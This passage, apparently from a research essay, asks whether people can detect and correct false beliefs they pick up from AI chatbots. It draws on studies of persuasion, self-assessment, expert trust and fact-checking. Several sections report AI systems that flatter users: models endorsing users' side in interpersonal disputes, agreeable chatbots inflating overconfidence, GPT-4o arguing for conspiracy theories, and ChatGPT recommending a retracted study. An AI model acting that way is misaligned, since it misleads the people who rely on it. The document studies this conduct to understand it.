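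Follow-ups of this kind also don't show why an effect faded. Participants may have forgotten the arguments, heard opposing ones from friends and newspapers, or found out that a particular claim was false. Only the last is correction, and it would make belief in false claims fade faster than belief in true ones. The 2025 and 2026 experiments can't detect this difference because their follow-ups asked people about their opinions again, not about the claims they had heard. If a chatbot turned someone against a wind farm by saying that it would kill a tenth of the local birds every year, the person might support the wind farm again a month later and still believe the figure. They might also forget the figure and remain opposed, without remembering any reason they could check.

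If people mostly forget, they will lose true beliefs along with false ones. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) gives some support for this. Researchers in three countries gave people a chatbot to help them tell true claims from false ones. A week later, no group that had received help showed a significant lasting gain. In India, people who had used the chatbot had become worse at the task relative to those who had received no help.

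### When nothing pushes back

Opposing messages can gradually weaken a belief acquired from AI only if the person hears them. In most of these experiments, people moved away from their original view and afterwards returned to the friends and news that had helped to form it. A false belief that suits a person's own side doesn't meet this opposition. If a chatbot wrongly tells a supporter of the governing party that the party's new law has halved burglaries, the people around them are likely to welcome the claim, and some will repeat it. No experiment seems to have followed false beliefs of this kind, so it is an inference that they last longer.

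Chatbots themselves may add a little to the effect. The Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask their own accounts the same election questions with memory of past conversations switched on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned towards the user's party by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The lean came from what the answers emphasised, and ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. A difference that small would be hard for any user to notice.

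A single conversation has a weak effect, and repetition did not strengthen it in Velez and colleagues' experiment. Weekly surveys showed no growth over the eight weeks, and participants whose conversations offered more openings to bring up basic income met the argument more than twice as often without being any more persuaded. The effect looked larger among people whose last opening came within a day of the final survey (0.099 standard deviations) than among those who had one within the last week (0.059). Rapid fading would produce this pattern, but the researchers caution that the groups also differed in how they used the chatbot. The mentions were short, with a median of 54 words, and came in conversations about something else. It is still unknown whether the effects of long political conversations would add up over months.

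A belief can also fade after someone has acted on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI models made people more likely to sign real petitions. In the 2026 contest with professional canvassers, people who had talked with the AI gave Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had talked about something else. When the researchers offered them a new bonus four and a half months later, the difference had disappeared, but the charity still had the first donation. Similarly, if a false claim changes people's votes two days before an election, many of them may have returned to their old opinion by the time the winner takes office. By then they may not remember the claim, and they would have no reason to check whether it was true.

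## Can people check what an AI tells them about themselves and the people close to them?

People can check a chatbot's claim about crime against official figures, but they have no comparable source for whether they are good listeners or why a sister has stopped phoning. Much of their experience of themselves and their families is a poor test of their opinions, and people misjudged themselves long before chatbots existed. They may still expect to know better than a chatbot because they have years of that experience.

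### How well people judge their own abilities

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier ones. The meta-analyses compared people's ratings of their own abilities with test scores, grades or supervisors' evaluations, and covered more than 330,000 people (Iowa State University, 2014). The average correlation was .29, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, then of 100 people in the top half for self-ratings, about 59 are also in the top half for performance, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

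The correlation ranged from .09 to .63 across the meta-analyses, and even at .63 the figure would be only about 72 in 100. *You're Not Always as Capable as You Think*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that people judged themselves more accurately on specific, simple tasks they had done before, and when performance was measured objectively. People get concrete feedback on their language skills, because others either understand them or don't, but they seldom get feedback on their nonverbal skills, so they can go on overrating those.

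Vague standards also make a favourable opinion hard to disprove. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) point out that researchers can sometimes compare self-evaluations with test scores, behaviour or experts' opinions, but people also rate themselves on traits such as honesty, which are much harder to measure. Three colleagues might each believe they are the best listener in the office. If one never interrupts, another remembers everything people say and the third gives good advice, all three may be right by their own definitions. *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation* (1989), by David Dunning and colleagues, found that people were more likely to rate themselves above average on vague traits, such as sophistication, than on clear ones, such as neatness.

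In their research review *Flawed Self-Assessment*, Dunning, Heath and Suls (2004) noted that other people sometimes predict how someone will do more accurately than that person does. But people often keep their opinions to themselves. Polite dinner guests smile and nod at a long story whether or not they enjoy it, so the storyteller can't tell from their reaction whether it was dull. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named people's reluctance to pass on bad news the "MUM effect", from "keeping mum".

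Suppose a chatbot tells someone that they are an unusually good judge of character. To test this, they would have to write down their first impression of each new acquaintance, wait until they knew the person well, and count how often they had been right. Most people would instead rely on a memorable success, such as the time they distrusted a man who turned out to be a thief.

### Forgetting bad results

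Even exact feedback corrects a belief only if people remember it. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020), the economist Florian Zimmermann gave people an IQ test and told them how they had done compared with some of the others in their group. People who estimated their own rank soon afterwards took both good and bad results into account. Among those who estimated it a month later, good results still affected the estimates, but the effect of bad results had largely disappeared. People also recalled bad results less accurately. Paying them more for accurate beliefs reduced the difference, which suggests that some of them could have remembered the bad results if they had tried.

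Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, found something similar among managers who competed repeatedly for bonuses and learned their ranking each time. The managers overestimated how well they would do and remembered their past results as better than they had been. Managers with more flattering memories tended to make more overconfident predictions. So people can stay overconfident for years even in a job that regularly gives them exact figures on their performance.

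People forget much of what they pick up about politics from a chatbot, but they can forget a correction to a belief about themselves and keep the belief. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also cites experiments in which people believed good news more readily than bad when they first heard it.

Neither Zimmermann's experiment nor the study of managers involved AI, but a chatbot could plausibly make bad results easier to dismiss. An applicant who fails to get a job may ask a chatbot why and read that the firm probably had an internal candidate. That may be true, but the applicant can rarely check, since firms seldom give their reasons. An applicant who gets a comforting explanation for every rejection will have little reason to reconsider their interview technique. No experiment seems to have tested whether explanations from AI make people forget unwelcome results sooner.

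### Agreeable chatbots and feeling better than average

An agreeable chatbot may raise people's opinion of themselves even when the conversation is about something else. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In one, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. Some talked about gun control with an ordinary version, some with a version told to validate their views, and some with a version told to question those views. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. In another experiment, people discussed abortion, immigration and health care with GPT-5. The last used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and separated chatbots that offered facts from chatbots that only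 agreed or disagreed.

The agreeable chatbots made people more certain and more extreme in their political views, mainly by giving one-sided facts. They also made people more inclined to think they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, even though a chatbot's agreement about gun control is no evidence of a person's empathy. People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so they were more likely to discount a challenge than a compliment.

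These effects came from chatbots instructed to be agreeable. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* notes that the standard models in these experiments had no effect on people's political attitudes. Longer use may not inflate people's self-ratings either. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Most participants had 12 conversations with an AI about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, and a control group used no AI. When participants compared themselves with the average person, those with a sycophantic AI did not rate themselves significantly higher than those with a neutral one (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations). When they compared themselves with particular people in their lives, the difference was slightly larger (0.11) but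 could still be chance.

The two sets of results may differ because Rathje and colleagues' participants rated themselves after one short conversation about politics, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues measured the change over three weeks. Perhaps a rise in self-regard fades within days, or perhaps discussing one's own questionable decisions is less flattering than discussing gun control, even when the AI approves of those decisions.

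### Judging work done with AI

People also have trouble judging their own performance when an AI helps them. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants with AI had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once on each problem. Afterwards, participants estimated how many problems they had solved. The second experiment added a group without AI and promised everyone a bonus for an accurate estimate.

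| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second experiment, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second experiment, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores by more than three points, but they still overestimated those scores by about as much as people without it did. One likely reason is that they could seldom tell ChatGPT's wrong answers from its right ones. In the second experiment, their average confidence was 86 out of 100 when they were right and 83 when they were wrong. ChatGPT working alone scored about 13.7, so someone who submitted and believed all its answers would have got about that score while thinking it was perfect. People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more.

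An answer key would quickly correct an estimate of this kind, but it would show only how well the person and ChatGPT did together. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of the subject, argues that a person's output used to be a fair guide to their competence, but a novice with AI can now produce work that looks like an expert's. A student who gets a good mark for an essay written largely by a chatbot gets accurate feedback on the essay but hardly any on their own writing. Participants in Fernandes and colleagues' first experiment thought they would have solved 11.6 problems without ChatGPT. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who took the same test without AI solved an average of 9.5.

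AI doesn't always make people overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups predicted their scores on a final test of six questions. On average, the group without AI underestimated its score by 0.93 questions and the group with only an AI assistant by 0.53, but the five groups did not differ significantly. People may underrate themselves on one kind of test and overrate themselves on another, with or without AI.

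The best evidence on how people misjudge the help they get from AI is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

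The measurements came from the programmers' own records. Each programmer had logged about 15 tasks, roughly half with AI, and still got the direction of the effect wrong. The effect is hard to detect because nobody does the same task both with and without AI, and task times differ by far more than 19 per cent. If they typically vary by a factor of two in either direction, a programmer who simply compared their typical times would need about 250 tasks with AI and 250 without for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 19 per cent slowdown. Becker and colleagues needed fewer because they pooled all 16 programmers and allowed for how long each task was expected to take.

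No AI system told the programmers they were working faster, so this wasn't strictly an AI-induced false belief. But it shows that people who get quick, clear feedback on each piece of work can still misjudge how they are doing overall. If a chatbot had told them it was saving them a fifth of their time, their experience would have seemed to confirm the claim.

The slowdown finding is out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18 per cent for those ten and by 4 per cent for the newcomers, though both margins of error included a slowdown. The true gain was probably larger, because 30 to 50 per cent of the programmers said they had withheld some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, and others declined to take part because they didn't want to work without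 it. The original trial may have had a milder form of this problem. One participant reported in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* having avoided submitting important or daunting tasks for the same reason.

So METR now has selective feedback on AI too. Better tools have probably made programmers' belief that AI speeds them up true, without making programmers any better at measuring the effect. METR (2026) also surveyed people about how AI affects their work, and the typical respondent thought it had made them three times as fast. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier misjudgement. If so, reading about other people's errors can make people more cautious about their own experience, though the survey does not show whose estimates were most accurate.

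People may not know how much they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people said they would use it for 33 per cent of a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47 per cent. On easy versions of the tasks, such as simple sums, the figures were 20 and 38 per cent, and using AI saved no measurable time or effort.

### Only one side of the story

Claims about other people are harder to check than claims about oneself, because people can't observe what others think. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their sister ignored their birthday, and the chatbot says she sounds resentful. She may be resentful, or ill, or hurt because the user forgot her birthday. If the user asks her, she may say "I'm fine" in all three cases. The chatbot can't tell which explanation is right either, because it has only the user's account, which may not mention the forgotten birthday.

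AI systems also tend to take the user's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers took 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had decided against the writer of every post, but the models on average endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51 per cent of cases. The models dated from 2025 or earlier. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which compared 102 models from 17 companies, found no trend towards greater sycophancy in newer ones.

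Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four forum disputes, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. Some talked to a sycophantic version that endorsed users about as often as commercial models did, and others to a version that disapproved. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or put things right.

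| Experiment | Participants | Effect of approval on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with replies presented as from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In their messages to the other person, 75 per cent of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approving ones. Neither the warmth of the reply nor whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI made a significant difference to these judgements. Many described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair". Its replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, and people who thought it was neutral had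 even less reason to wonder what it had left out.

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, where participants had their own memories of what happened. The live experiment shows that how sure people were of being in the right depended partly on which AI they got. It can't show which participants were wrong, because nobody asked the other people involved for their version. Some of those who refused to apologise may have been in the right.

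It is also unclear how much of the difference came from approval, because Cheng and colleagues compared it only with disapproval. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in a separate study of 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had talked with the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more than those who had talked with the neutral one, and were no less able to see the other side. Disapproval may have caused much of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments by making people think again. Or neutrality and approval may have much the same effect, since Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies and found that people often took them as approval. People may hold a one-sided account just as firmly when an AI merely fails to question it as when the AI endorses it.

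A person who decides not to apologise also loses the evidence an apology would have produced. If the sister had answered it with relief, or with her own account of March, they would have learned something about her motives. They learn little from her silence, because she might stay silent whether she is resentful or hurt.

### When a hostile reading comes true

Acting on a false belief about someone's motives can make it come true. Suppose 100 people each have a friend who hasn't replied to a message for a week. Eighty of the friends are busy and 20 are annoyed. If everyone sends a warm second message, 8 of the busy friends and 14 of the annoyed ones reply coldly. If a chatbot suggests that the friends are being disrespectful, and everyone sends an accusing message instead, 48 of the busy friends and 18 of the annoyed ones reply coldly.

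| Second message | Cold replies from busy friends | Cold replies from annoyed friends | Share of cold replies that come from annoyed friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 8 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 64% |
| Accusing | 48 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 27% |

The accusing message triples the number of cold replies, from 22 to 66, and makes each one much weaker evidence that the friend was already annoyed. A cold reply then barely changes the odds of that, but a person who didn't allow for their own tone would take it as proof that the chatbot was right. They might then describe the reply to the chatbot, giving it a real example of hostility to work with. Even someone who later regrets the message can't find out how the friend would have answered a kinder one.

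Psychologists have shown in the laboratory that expecting hostility can provoke it. In *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction* (1978), Mark Snyder and William Swann had pairs of people play a competitive game in which they could distract each other with noise. Players who expected a hostile opponent used the noise more aggressively, and their opponents responded in kind. Geraldine Downey and colleagues found a similar pattern among real couples in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy in Close Relationships* (1998). Women who anxiously expected rejection behaved more negatively when discussing a conflict with their partner, which helped to explain why their partners were angrier afterwards. People who expected rejection were also more likely to have broken up a year later, and the break-up could then confirm their expectation. Neither study involved AI, and no experiment seems to have followed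 people who acted on a chatbot's interpretation of someone else's motives. But the effect requires only a belief about another person, whatever its source.

An overly favorable judgment of someone can come true in the same way, as when a manager gives the best projects to an employee whom a chatbot has overpraised, but it does much less harm.

### Feedback that gets through

Exam results can be hard to explain away. Suppose a chatbot tells a student that they know about 80 per cent of a subject when they know 50 per cent. On a 40-question exam, they get about 20 right, a score that someone who knew 80 per cent would get less than once in 10,000 attempts. A single exam corrects the belief because it asks many separate questions with right answers. The student may still forget the result, as Zimmermann's participants did, but a certificate or a failed course tends to remind them.

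Job applications give much weaker feedback. Suppose a strong application succeeds 10 per cent of the time and a weak one 5 per cent. A person who is 80 per cent sure that theirs is strong, because a chatbot praised it, should still be about 58 per cent sure after 20 rejections in a row. An offer is better evidence, since a strong application is twice as likely to get one, but most applicants get few. Pay is better feedback for some workers than for others. A freelance translator whose clients don't come back has a good reason to doubt a chatbot's praise of their translations. An employee's salary may depend more on the firm's budget than on their work.

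AI advice can also improve people's judgements, even when the AI is sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports an experiment in which 1,500 people each made ten decisions, from dividing money with a stranger to forecasting the stock market. The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for what they were already inclined to do than against it. Yet it brought people with opposite inclinations 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and it made people slightly more accurate (by 0.12 standard deviations) on questions with a right answer. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82 per cent expected the chatbot to drive people further apart. The chatbot's one-sided replies still included facts and objections that people had missed.

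These results make it less likely that ordinary chatbots steadily strengthen whatever people already think. But the results come from decisions in which the chatbot could supply relevant facts. In a family quarrel it has only the user's account, and if it simply agrees, its agreement is no evidence about the sister, for the reason Batista and Griffiths gave. The user can ask it to argue the sister's side, which may bring up explanations they hadn't considered, but they still have to ask her to find out which one is true.

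Friends and relatives who know both people are a better source, if they are willing to be frank. In an experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues had participants discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral AI, then imagine discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected that making that person understand would take more effort, and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through. Both effects were small (0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations). In the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic AI were a little less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they spent just as much time with others, so their friends had just as many chances to disagree with them if the subject came up.

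## Can other people or institutions supply the missing correction?

People never test most of what they know. Hardly anyone has checked for themselves that smoking causes lung cancer, yet most people rightly believe it, because researchers tested it and doctors, teachers and newspapers passed on the result. This suggests an objection to judging a domain by the feedback it gives individuals. If trials, courts, journalists, friends and experts keep people's beliefs about a subject accurate, it hardly matters that their own experience would not. On this view, a domain is dangerous only where this outside correction also fails.

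Researchers could correct a false claim that the vitamin tablets reduce colds much faster than a user could. A user relying on their own colds would need about 880 winters. A one-winter trial that gave the tablets to 1,600 people and dummy pills to another 1,600 would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 55 to 50 per cent in the share of people who catch a cold. Finding no effect would be nearly five times as likely if the claim were false as if it were true, so three trials that found no effect could lower someone's confidence in the claim from 90 per cent to less than 10 per cent.

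But the results have to reach the user, who then has to believe the researchers over the chatbot. Deciding whom to believe is an old problem. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

### Choosing between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Someone who hears one thing about vitamins from a chatbot and the opposite from a pharmacist has to make this choice. They asked because they knew little about vitamins, so they can't use their own knowledge to decide.

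The apparent quality of an AI's arguments is a poor guide to whether its claims are true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, but in the first experiment people rated the arguments for the theory slightly higher than the arguments against it (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5) and thought the two AIs about equally unbiased. They had chosen theories they already found half credible, which may explain part of the difference.

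Counting the experts on each side helps only if they formed their opinions at least partly independently. Suppose two sources would each endorse a claim 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 40 per cent of the time if it were false. One endorsement doubles the odds that the claim is true, and a second, independent one doubles them again. If the second source just repeats the first, its endorsement adds nothing. The same is true when a friend confirms a chatbot's claim after asking the same chatbot, though the user may not know where the friend's opinion came from.

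It is often easier to find out what an expert stands to gain. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies.

Goldman thinks that the best evidence about an expert may be their track record, because some claims that only an expert can make today will later be easy for anyone to check. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Few people can predict it, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe can look up. An astronomer who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that other people don't, and a layperson can reasonably extend some of that trust to the astronomer's students and to colleagues the astronomer vouches for. Goldman admits that laypeople can seldom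 get a track record when they need one. Jurors, for instance, can't leave a trial to investigate the expert witnesses.

Chatbots ought to do well by this standard, because researchers can test them on thousands of questions with known answers, more than any doctor or lawyer would agree to answer. But a chatbot's good score does not show how well people will do with its help, as Bean and colleagues found with medical scenarios. Companies also replace their models so often that a published record may describe a system few people still use.

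### Fields that outsiders cannot test

Nguyen argues in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* that in some fields laypeople have no track record by which to judge experts. Anyone can see that planes rarely crash, which is a good reason to trust aeronautical engineers. Laypeople can't judge particle physics directly, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and their reactors work. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has no test that outsiders can judge and no link to a field that has one. His most likely candidates are morality and aesthetics. In morality, for example, a person already needs fairly good judgement to recognise good advice.

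Someone whose starting beliefs are badly wrong will therefore tend to pick bad advisers, who confirm those beliefs. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and points out that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. People who start out roughly right can do better. If a friend keeps raising points that they recognize as good but had missed, they have reason to think the friend understands the subject better than they do. But the same reasoning can mislead someone who starts out badly wrong, since a racist may find a more extreme racist's points just as illuminating.

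Nguyen accepts that there may be no perfect islands, only fields that are harder to check than others. Judgements about family and friends seem to be among the harder ones. Someone who blames their sister for a quarrel will think a friend who also blames her is perceptive. A sycophantic chatbot makes it easier to be misled this way, because the person doesn't have to look for an adviser who shares their mistake.

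Economists study a similar problem in markets for credence goods, such as car repairs, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) lists three ways for an expert seller to cheat: doing too little, doing too much, and charging for a bigger job than the one done.

| What the garage does | Cars that run afterwards | Unnecessary large repairs |
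|---|---|---|
| The repair that each car needs | 100 | 0 |
| The large repair every time | 100 | 70 |
| The small repair every time | 70 | 0 |

Customers of the third garage will notice that something is wrong, but the first two garages have identical records. Goldman gives car repair as an example of expertise that laypeople can verify. They can verify that a mechanic can fix the car, but not that the car needed all the work.

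Some qualities of a product are never visible to the buyer, such as whether an egg came from a free-range hen. *Contesting fake news* (2025) applies this idea to news, which readers usually can't verify just by reading.

Buyers can sometimes get honest service without getting any feedback. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), a laboratory study by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter, found that buyers did much better when sellers were liable for problems they had failed to fix. Letting buyers see which treatment they had received made little difference. But liability works only if someone notices the failure, so it does more to deter sellers from providing too little treatment than from providing too much. The same is probably true of AI advice. A family can sue over a death, as in the case of the woman who stopped taking her epilepsy medicine, but few people would sue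 over a useless vitamin tablet.

### Where AI weakens correction

A person who asks a chatbot may no longer ask the friend or expert who would have objected. If someone now asks a chatbot about supplements instead of a pharmacist cousin, the cousin never hears about them. In KFF's March poll, many people who had asked AI about their health did not follow up with a doctor, though some might not have seen one anyway. Court filings are safer than most uses of AI because an opposing lawyer reads them.

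A chatbot can also fail to pass on a correction that an institution has already made. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste. ChatGPT called one study the most directly relevant without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017. Researchers made the same mistake, since 19 of that study's 94 citations came after the retraction. This single example doesn't show how often chatbots recommend retracted work.

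### Where AI supplies correction

AI can also correct people whom others have failed to persuade. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory and answered their evidence. A control group talked with it about something unrelated. The conversations about the theory lasted about eight minutes and reduced belief in it by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still present two months later.

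Political opinions that people acquire from AI mostly fade within months, and corrections often fade too. In two experiments with nearly 7,000 people, *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (Song, Chae and Groeling, 2026) found that the effect of a fact-check is often temporary.

The paper on conspiracy beliefs needed correcting. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers learned of inconsistencies in their reporting and problems with their public data, then found that they had not screened participants in the way the paper described. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The corrected data still showed a lasting reduction in belief of about 20 per cent. Scientific correction worked here, but it came two years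 after publication, and many people who read about the study in 2024 will never hear of the correction.

Researchers later tested why the conversations work. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) changed one feature at a time in conversations with 2,193 Americans. The effect survived when the researchers warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, halved the length of the AI's replies or replaced the conversation with one tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts and arguments. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations also work on people who think they are talking to a human. A well-informed friend might therefore do as well, but few friends know the evidence on every theory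 someone might believe.

If AI corrects false beliefs mainly by presenting evidence, it should be less useful where little evidence exists. The experiments in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold* fit this prediction. They took place within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist. Conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 12 to 17 in the original experiments on mostly older theories. The conversations were still more effective than a list of the known facts. In the Trump experiment, where little was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging people to wait for it.

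AI can also strengthen false beliefs. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment on promoting conspiracy theories, an AI that argued against a theory reduced belief by 12.1 points, and one that argued for it increased belief by 13.6. That model had almost no safeguards, but the ordinary version of GPT-4o increased belief nearly as much. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, the increase fell to 4.6 points, while the reduction stayed at about 11. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

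These experiments also contain one of the few direct tests of whether people can be talked out of a false belief they got from an AI. After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came within minutes, from researchers who knew exactly which claims were false, whereas outside a laboratory nobody knows which conversations need correcting.

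### Does AI correction teach people to correct themselves?

If people learned from an AI how to recognise false claims, they could keep correcting themselves without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested for this over four weeks, using news headlines with pictures, some real and some made by AI. In each of three sessions, participants judged four items alone, then judged them again after discussing them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could search the web. Finally, they judged new items alone. Of the 105 people who started, 67 completed the study and passed its attention checks.

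Participants were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the AI than without it on the same items. But when they judged new items alone at the end of a session, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last week than in the first. Nearly all of this decline came from fake items, and they recognised real ones about as well as before. By the end, 18 of the 67 participants had come to feel that the AI was teaching them to spot false information, though the group as a whole had got worse at this.

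The study is weaker evidence of lost skill than it may seem. At the start of each session, before anyone had used the AI that day, accuracy was 6.8 points lower in the last week than in the first, which could be chance (the confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). The decline was sharper just after people had used the AI, when they may have been tired or have stopped making an effort once they were used to its help. No group did the same task for four weeks without AI, so boredom could also explain some of the fall. The study is firmer evidence that a month of correct, well-argued help did not make people better at the task.

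How the AI helps may matter. Participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to do better afterwards on fake items, while those whose chatbot asked how confident they were tended to do worse. These are correlations from a small sample, and the researchers tested many strategies. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* quotes Valdemar Danry, who co-led the study, as saying that AIs that ask questions teach people more than AIs that give answers, but are slower and take more effort to use. Testing that would require randomly assigning people to each kind of AI.

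### Substitutes for missing feedback

People can also create feedback that the world doesn't provide by itself. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, though mostly without AI.

Forecasters can write down a probability for each event and score it afterwards, usually with the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Suppose someone scores their belief in 100 claims from a chatbot, of which 70 turn out to be true.

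| Confidence in every claim | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

A person who is 90 per cent sure of everything scores no better than one who is unsure of everything. The best strategy is to give the probability one believes, so the score rewards honesty as well as knowledge.

Politics is the domain best suited to scoring forecasts, at least for events with a date. Tetlock's experts could explain away a failed forecast, which is harder when the question and the deadline are fixed in advance. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Less than an hour of training in reasoning about probabilities improved people's scores by 6 to 11 per cent compared with a control group, and practice also helped. But a good score for predicting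 whether a bill will pass is little help in judging what the law will do, since nobody can observe the same country without the law.

Calibration training needs questions with known answers, because asking people how sure they are is not enough unless they also see the answers. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, people made almost all their progress after the first round of feedback, so the training can be short. An employer could show lawyers 50 of a chatbot's summaries of court decisions, ask how sure they were of each, and then reveal which were wrong. The same would work for code with hidden security holes or for common medical questions. Because the skill carries over poorly to other subjects, the questions should come from the subject in which people will use the AI, and they would need to change as the AI's mistakes did.

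Hogarth and Soyer's method of simulated experience works where someone already knows the relevant rates, as in medical testing. Suppose 1 per cent of people have a disease, and a test detects 80 per cent of cases but gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, 8 who are ill and 99 who are healthy will test positive, so someone who tests positive has only a 7.5 per cent chance of being ill. Many people guess far higher. Someone who watches a series of simulated positive results will see, without doing any algebra, that only about 1 in 13 is a real case.

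A simulation can also show people how little they can learn from their own experience. The vitamin user could watch a hundred imaginary people take useless tablets for ten winters and see how many had fewer colds than usual and would credit the tablets. Savers could do the same with share tips picked at random. But the rates have to come from trials or reliable records. If the chatbot that made the false claim also writes the simulation, it may build in the same error, and the tablets will appear to work.

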